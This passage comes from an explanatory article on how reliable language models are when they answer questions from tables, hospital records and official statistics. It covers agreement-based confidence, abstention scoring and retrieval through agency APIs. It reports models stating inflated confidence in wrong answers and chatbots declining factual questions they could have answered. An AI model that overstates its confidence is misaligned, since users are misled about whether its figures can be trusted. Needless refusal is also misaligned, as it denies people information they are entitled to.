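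Format agreement doesn't always perform as well as sampling, either. On WikiTableQuestions, the two had similar AUROCs with Llama, but the most common of five sampled answers was right 80.4% of the time, against 69.6% for the most common answer across formats. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, since only the format prompt asked for a confidence score. On TableBench, format agreement had a lower AUROC than sampling for all three models tested with both methods.

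Combining format agreement with both sampling methods raised Llama's AUROC on WikiTableQuestions to 0.82, from 0.74 for the best single method on the same test questions. The combination takes nine calls per question, so it is better suited to preparing a quarterly report than to answering questions in a chat.

### Recalibration using the table

A program can also correct a model's stated confidence. If a model usually states 98% but is right 69% of the time, the program can learn from a set of graded answers to replace 98% with 69%. Two standard methods of this kind reduced Llama's ECE from 0.32 to about 0.03. AUROC stayed at 0.52 because these methods don't change how the scores rank the answers.

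Voss therefore added information about the table and the question:

P(correct) = σ(*w*₀*c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and the *x* values describe features such as the number of rows and columns, the column types, and the length of the question. The program learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from graded answers, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. If the weight for the number of rows is negative, an answer about a 500-row table gets a lower score than one about a 5-row table, even if the stated confidence is 98% for both.

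This raised AUROC to 0.62, well below format agreement. Most of the improvement must come from the added features, since stated confidence alone was barely better than guessing. In effect, the program learned that large tables and complicated questions lead to more errors, which a user could know before the model answers. The method takes only one call per question, but someone has to grade enough answers to train it.

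### Wrong in the same way every time

All the agreement methods share one limit. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and its score will then be 1.

Some errors in reading tables are likely to repeat across samples. If a database has one column for forecasts and another for actual revenue, a model may choose the forecasts every time. The column is the same in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, so changing the format won't expose the error. It also won't expose a typo in a cell, or a model that takes "grew fastest" to mean "added the most dollars". Changing the format mainly tests whether the model can find the right cells in the table.

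Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat when answering trivia and science questions. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low AUROC for self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy.

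They also found that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If this also holds for table questions, checking for agreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) makes a related distinction between errors that persist when the prompt is reworded and errors that occur at random.

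Agreement is still useful evidence that an answer is correct. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agreement distinguished right from wrong answers on mathematics and science questions with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85. But agreement could be as strong for wrong answers as for right ones, for example when most votes went to one plausible wrong option.

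Asking a different model can expose some of the repeated errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, different models tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models from 2026 on 41 questions about financial documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were failed by at least four models under the original scoring and 14% under a revised one. Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, in which case comparing them would reveal a problem.

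### What a review threshold would catch

Voss reports that accuracy exceeds 85% when the answers from all four formats agree and drops below 40% when fewer than three agree. A company could accept an answer when all four agree and send the rest to a person. On WikiTableQuestions, all four agreed for 60.7% of DeepSeek-V3's answers, so a person would check the other 39.3%. Overall, 72.3% of the model's answers were right.

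The first column below shows what would happen to 100 such answers if exactly 85% of the accepted ones were right. The other two columns use Voss's approximate figures for Llama 3.3 70B. With four formats, the model reached about 80% accuracy on the 66% of answers with the highest scores. With five samples, it reached 90% accuracy on 73% of answers.

| Per 100 questions | DeepSeek-V3, four formats | Llama, four formats | Llama, five samples |
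|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 61 | 66 | 73 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong answers caught | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Right answers sent to review | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The reviewer would catch roughly 57% to 67% of the errors, and about half of the answers sent to review would be right. That is much more efficient than checking answers at random, but 7 to 13 wrong answers per 100 would still go through without review, with high scores. The Llama figures also suggest that not every model exceeds 85% accuracy when all the formats agree. If DeepSeek's accepted answers were only 80% accurate, 12 errors would go through instead of 9.

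The company can't fix this with a stricter threshold, because no score is higher than full agreement. It could add more formats or samples, combine several methods, or check the accepted answers in another way, such as by recalculating totals.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a more careful way to set a threshold. The company first grades a sample of answers. For each possible threshold, it calculates how high the true error rate among accepted answers could plausibly be, given the size of the sample. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which this upper estimate stays within its limit. If 12 of 200 accepted answers in the sample are wrong, the observed error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be nearly 10%, so a company with a limit of 8% would reject this threshold. If no threshold passes, a person has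 to review every answer. The guarantee depends on later questions resembling those in the sample.

### Tests on models from 2026

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) is the most direct recent test on tables. In October 2026, they had three language models judge 2,000 true-or-false claims from TabFact. They repeated each request, both unchanged and with the table in other formats. The last column shows how well agreement among ten answers separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

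| Model | Accuracy, % | Verdicts changed on re-sending, % | Verdicts changed by a new format, % | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 79.0 | 13.5 | 14.8–19.9 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.5 | 0.7 | 4.3–7.7 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 0.7 | 4.3–7.0 | 0.57 |

The four formats are the ones Voss used. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off and with some randomness, so most of the changes in its verdicts had little to do with the format. The other two models ran without randomness, and changing the format clearly affected their verdicts. Even so, no single format changed more than 7.7% of Qwen's verdicts. Since 17.5% of its verdicts were wrong, more than half of its errors remained under each new format.

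Llama's AUROC of 0.57 is far below the 0.75 that the same model reached with five samples on WikiTableQuestions. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so a model's wrong answers are more likely to match than when it can choose among many numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. These probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 in a single request. But decision models can only choose from a fixed list, so they can check whether the East grew faster than the North but can't calculate by how much. They also gave wrong verdicts on 4% to 5% of the claims that stayed the same under every rewrite of the table. Jev, the most accurate of the four, got about 10% of its verdicts wrong,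 and nearly half of those errors were of this kind.

Evidence from 2026 on stated confidence comes mostly from tasks that don't involve tables, and it is mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses general questions, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.19 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst ECE of all the models listed, at 0.34.

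In the financial test by Sánchez, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers when it received only the relevant documents. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the answers it gave the highest confidence, which averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. When the researcher hid the relevant documents among others, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. The revised scoring lowers this to about 50%, because the original grader had marked some correct answers wrong over their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

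GPT-5.6 Sol was much better calibrated when judging whether portraits were real or AI-generated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. The same model can therefore be well calibrated on one task and overconfident on another, so anyone relying on its stated confidence about tables should first test it on graded questions about similar tables.

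## Health records and official statistics

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong figure would do. In a hospital, the harm can be serious. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a query that misses a patient's penicillin allergy. A wrong growth rate in a government briefing rarely hurts anyone directly, but people may copy it or base decisions on it.

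The two settings also differ in who can check an answer. A doctor who asks for one patient's latest potassium level can check it in the record. If a manager asks how many patients stayed longer than ten days last year, the answer may depend on thousands of rows, too many to check by eye. Official statistics are public, so anyone can look up the right figure, but people often ask a chatbot to avoid doing that.

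Hospitals keep patient records in databases of linked tables, so most systems that answer questions about them write SQL queries. An official statistic may be a single number in a small table, but the same quantity often exists in several versions, with different dates, units and definitions.

### Questions from hospital staff

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) collected questions for *EHRSQL* from 222 hospital staff, including physicians, nurses and insurance claim reviewers. Some questions need a single value from a patient's record, and others need a calculation such as a survival rate. Many depend on expressions of time, and some can't be answered from the database.

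A 2024 competition tested whether systems abstain when a question can't be answered. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which had 1,167 questions about a database of 100 patients. Of the questions, 233 (20%) were unanswerable, for example because they referred to a column that didn't exist.

The competition scored each question as follows, where *c* is the penalty:

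- A correct query earns 1 point.
- Abstaining from an unanswerable question also earns 1 point.
- Abstaining from an answerable question earns 0 points.
- A wrong query, or any query for an unanswerable question, loses *c* points.

The final score is the average as a percentage. The main ranking used a penalty of 10, so one wrong answer cancelled ten right ones.

Suppose a test has ten questions, eight answerable and two unanswerable. Here are four ways a system might handle them:

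| System | Right answers | Right abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers | Score, *c* = 0 | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 70% | −230% |
| Answers if fairly sure | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 80% | −20% |
| Answers if very sure | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Never answers | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

With the penalty, the first system scores (7 − 3 × 10)/10 = −2.3, or −230%. Without the penalty, it ties with the third system, which makes no mistakes. The second system makes only one mistake, but the penalty puts its score below that of a system that never answers.

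Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, a system facing a penalty of 10 should answer only if its confidence in its query is at least 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold should be higher if the question might be unanswerable, because abstaining might then earn a point.

### Eight wrong answers, or 849

Eight teams completed the competition. Their wrong answers can be counted from the published scores. For the winners, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 lowered the score from 88.17% to 81.32%. That loss of 6.85 points is ten times the share of wrong answers, so the share is 0.685%, or 8 of the 1,167 questions. The same calculation gives the counts for the other teams:

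| Team | Right answers and right abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers | Score, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research and KAIST | 1,029 | 130 | 8 | 81.3% |
| PromptMind | 964 | 194 | 9 | 74.9% |
| ProbGate | 956 | 202 | 9 | 74.2% |
| KU-DMIS | 841 | 311 | 15 | 59.2% |
| AIRI NLP | 804 | 334 | 29 | 44.0% |
| LTRC-IIITH | 780 | 360 | 27 | 43.7% |
| Saama Technologies | 621 | 526 | 20 | 36.1% |
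| Project PRIMUS | 165 | 153 | 849 | −713.4% |

The winning system gave very few wrong answers while abstaining from only about one in seven of the answerable questions. PromptMind accepted a query only if three models agreed, and KU-DMIS sampled several queries and abstained if they were inconsistent. Project PRIMUS used a small model without further training and would have scored much higher if it had abstained from every question.

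These results may be better than a hospital would get. Some teams adapted their models to the test questions, and Lee and colleagues warn that this may not work when questions arrive in real time. ProbGate also set its threshold using the share of unanswerable questions in the validation set, and a hospital wouldn't know that share in advance.

No team had a positive score under the strictest penalty, where *c* equals the number of questions and one mistake outweighs everything a system gets right. Lee and colleagues conclude, correctly, that the systems are still far from completely reliable. But this penalty is so strict that a single error in the reference answers could give a perfect system a negative score. It also counts all mistakes equally. A hospital might tolerate an occasional wrong count of last year's admissions but not a missed allergy, so it would make sense to vary the penalty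 with the question.

### Checking a query before it runs

A hospital can also add a second system that inspects each query before the database runs it. Lee, Chay and Choi built *SCARE* to test such checkers. It has 4,200 questions, each with a query written by one of seven systems. The checker has to keep a correct query, repair a faulty one, or flag the question as ambiguous or unanswerable. Each of these four cases makes up a quarter of the test.

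Many of the faulty queries would run without an error. When asked how many people were admitted to the hospital, one system counted the rows of the admissions table, so it counted a patient admitted three times as three people. When asked for a patient's address, another returned the column `admission_location` under the name "address". A question about how many patients received a drug "in enough doses" is ambiguous and can't be answered until someone defines "enough".

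Lee and colleagues found a trade-off between classifying questions and correcting queries. The models had difficulty repairing faulty queries without breaking correct ones, and recognising subtle ambiguities. The four cases are equally common in the test, so the results don't show how many false alarms a checker would raise in a hospital where most queries are already correct.

Some queries labelled correct may also be right only by luck. One question is about a patient's intensive care visits "since 2100" (the database moves dates into the future to protect patients' identities). The query that *SCARE* marks as correct counts only visits that began in the year 2100. The benchmark scores a query by its result, so this one passes if the patient had no later visits, but it could give a wrong count for another patient.

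### Reading patient records

Other tests compare querying the records with reading them. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) uses records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, and asks each question in a clinician's words and in a patient's. No model got more than 42% right overall.

When OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, retrieved the records and then read them, it answered 33% of the clinicians' questions correctly. Another 36% of attempts failed, apparently because the records were too long for the model to process. The remaining 31% or so were wrong answers, which are more dangerous than failures because the user can't tell them from right ones. Excluding the failed attempts, accuracy was 51%.

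When models read the records directly, they generally did better on questions in clinicians' words, but when they wrote queries, they did better on questions in patients' words. *FHIRPath-QA* attributes the advantage of clinical wording to models relying on words that the question and the record share. A hospital that tests a system only on its doctors' questions may therefore learn little about how well the system will serve patients.

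*EHRStruct* (2025) found that accuracy varied widely by task. On seven tasks that rely mainly on the data in structured health records, Gemini 2.5 scored between 36% and 97%, and GPT-4.1 between 11% and 96%. On four tasks that also require medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5's AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.62. Specialised medical models did much worse. On the first of the seven tasks, the best of the five specialised models scored 17%, compared with 95% for Gemini 2.5.

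There is little evidence on how models read laboratory results, medication lists and clinical trial tables. The scores above combine different kinds of records and questions, so they don't measure how often a model misreads a dose or gives a laboratory value in the wrong unit. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Asking chatbots for official figures

Tests of official statistics are small, but most of them found very low accuracy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth rates for most countries in its *World Economic Outlook*. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates from the latest issue, covering the G7 group of large economies from 2018 to 2025. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) quotes the results:

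| How the researchers asked | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication supplied | 5 | 14% |

These are presumably percentages of individual figures, since 14% of five tables isn't a whole number. Each table should have 56 figures. It's surprising that supplying the publication didn't help. But five requests in one conversation aren't independent tests, because the model can copy an early mistake into every later table.

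The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a test of one question on several chatbots and search tools. In June 2025, the researchers asked how much the UK's gross domestic product (GDP) changed in each quarter of 1973. These are some of the answers, in per cent, with the current figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in the first row:

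| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Google's search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 3.7 or 13.2 |

Claude found the right ONS page but used its yearly figures instead of the quarterly ones, and declined to answer. One question can't give a reliable error rate, and the products were changing quickly. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports that when the researchers checked again in September, Gemini and Google's search summary gave matching answers.

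*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* reports a larger test that Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues ran for the US government in July 2025. They asked free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini six questions about specific figures in each of two public datasets, repeating each question ten times. CDC PLACES estimates how common health problems are in each area, and USAspending records federal spending. The chatbots gave the right figure 2.1% of the time for PLACES and never for USAspending.

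Many of the failures were refusals rather than wrong figures. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. The two have similar accuracy, but a scoring rule like the one in the hospital competition would rate Gemini far higher.

Both chatbots correctly answered 88% to 100% of the questions about how the agencies produce the data. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, found the same contrast with data on education and jobs. According to Giving Compass's summary of its evaluation, models explained concepts well, but quality dropped sharply when they had to retrieve a specific figure, such as enrolment at a particular school. A user who gets a good answer about how a dataset works may then trust the model's figures too much.

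### Why wrong figures look plausible

Many of the wrong figures would be correct for a slightly different question. One cause is that statistical offices publish early estimates and revise them as more data arrive, sometimes decades later. ChatGPT's answer for 1973 matched an old ONS page, whose figures for the first two quarters differ by 0.1 points from the current ones. The old page is still online at almost the same address. Jaan Nellis, one of the researchers, told Research Live that such outdated pages were the main cause of the errors.

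A model that answers from memory can also blend different published versions of a statistic. In *Total Recall*, Federal Reserve researchers Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for US economic figures without web search. Its typical error for the 2010s was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment but 1.07 points for GDP growth, which is revised more and changes more from quarter to quarter.

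When the researchers asked for the fully revised growth rate, the model's answers for 1980 to 2019 were best described as a mixture of about 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. If the first estimate was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%, this mixture gives

0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0 ≈ 2.6

The agency never published 2.6%, so searching its old releases wouldn't show where the number came from.

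Dates can cause the same kind of confusion even without a revision. The 2024 release of PLACES contains data from 2022, but chatbots asked for a 2022 figure typically looked in the 2022 release, which has older data. Mendoza and colleagues found that this was the usual source of wrong answers about PLACES. For USAspending, the chatbots often used outdated numbers from news articles and other reports.

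*Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) shows a chatbot giving 117.1 for a country's government debt. The IMF's figures were 123.3 for gross debt and 97.6 for net debt, which subtracts some of the government's financial assets. The chatbot's answer matches neither, but a reader who doesn't know there are two definitions has no reason to doubt it.

Google's answer for 1973 probably includes a confusion of this kind. It gave two figures for the last quarter, and one of them, 3.7%, matches the change over a year, although the question asked about the change over a quarter. The four ONS changes multiply to 1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037, so GDP was 3.7% higher in that quarter than a year earlier.

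A shared unit can hide a similar difference. The United States usually reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, while the UK reports the change in the quarter itself. Growth of 0.5% in a quarter is about 2.0% at an annual rate. Both figures are percentages, so a table that mixes them looks normal.

### What statistical agencies have changed

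The IMF's remedy is StatGPT, which uses a language model to turn the user's question into a query for an official agency's API, an interface through which programs request data. The published figure then comes from the agency's database, not from the model. Tebrake and colleagues write that this retrieves the exact figure "every time". It should prevent invented and misremembered numbers, but the model can still query the wrong series, such as net debt when the user meant gross debt. By July 2025, the Market Research Society had seen only demonstrations of StatGPT, which wasn't yet connected to the UK's own sources.

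American agencies have tried a similar approach using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server tells the model which data it can request and how. Mendoza and colleagues built servers for PLACES and USAspending and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on ten questions about PLACES, and reached 89.5% on 19 questions about USAspending. The average for the two datasets rose from 18% to 95%. (The official announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes this as an improvement "by 95%", but it was an improvement of 77 points.)

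The 95% applies only to questions that the servers' tools could answer. Another three questions about USAspending needed data that the server didn't offer. On these, the server sometimes made things worse, because Claude tried the tools it had and gave wrong answers where it had previously given none. An agency that offers only part of its data through a server should therefore also use the server to inform the model of what is missing.

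*AI Chatbot* (America's DataHub, 2026), a summary of a pilot for federal statistics, reports that a language model combined with a large data store returned figures with 100% accuracy. The summary is a short list of lessons learned and does not give the number or difficulty of the questions, so it is weaker evidence than the MCP test.

Agencies have also begun to change how they describe their data. In *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (2025), the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology asks them to move from "machine-readable" to "machine-understandable" data by giving detailed context for each item. For example, a program can read a column headed "2022", but the label should specify whether that is the year of collection or of release. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, likewise found that clear descriptions of the data were critical when models analysed complex statistics.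 They also found that models made large errors when they reasoned without running code.

The US Census Bureau has published a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for some of its data, and the Government Publishing Office has one for official documents, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. Luke Keller, the Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, called the protocol "one of many answers". Another agency offers a tool that checks whether a statistical website is ready for AI.

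These changes help only if the chatbot uses the new sources and reports what they contain. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that a figure can reach the user without its reference period or a note about revisions, and calls on statistical offices to monitor how chatbots restate their data. The US Department of Commerce is working with the National Science Foundation and others on a way to measure how accurately models answer questions about federal data, and may release it as an open-source tool.
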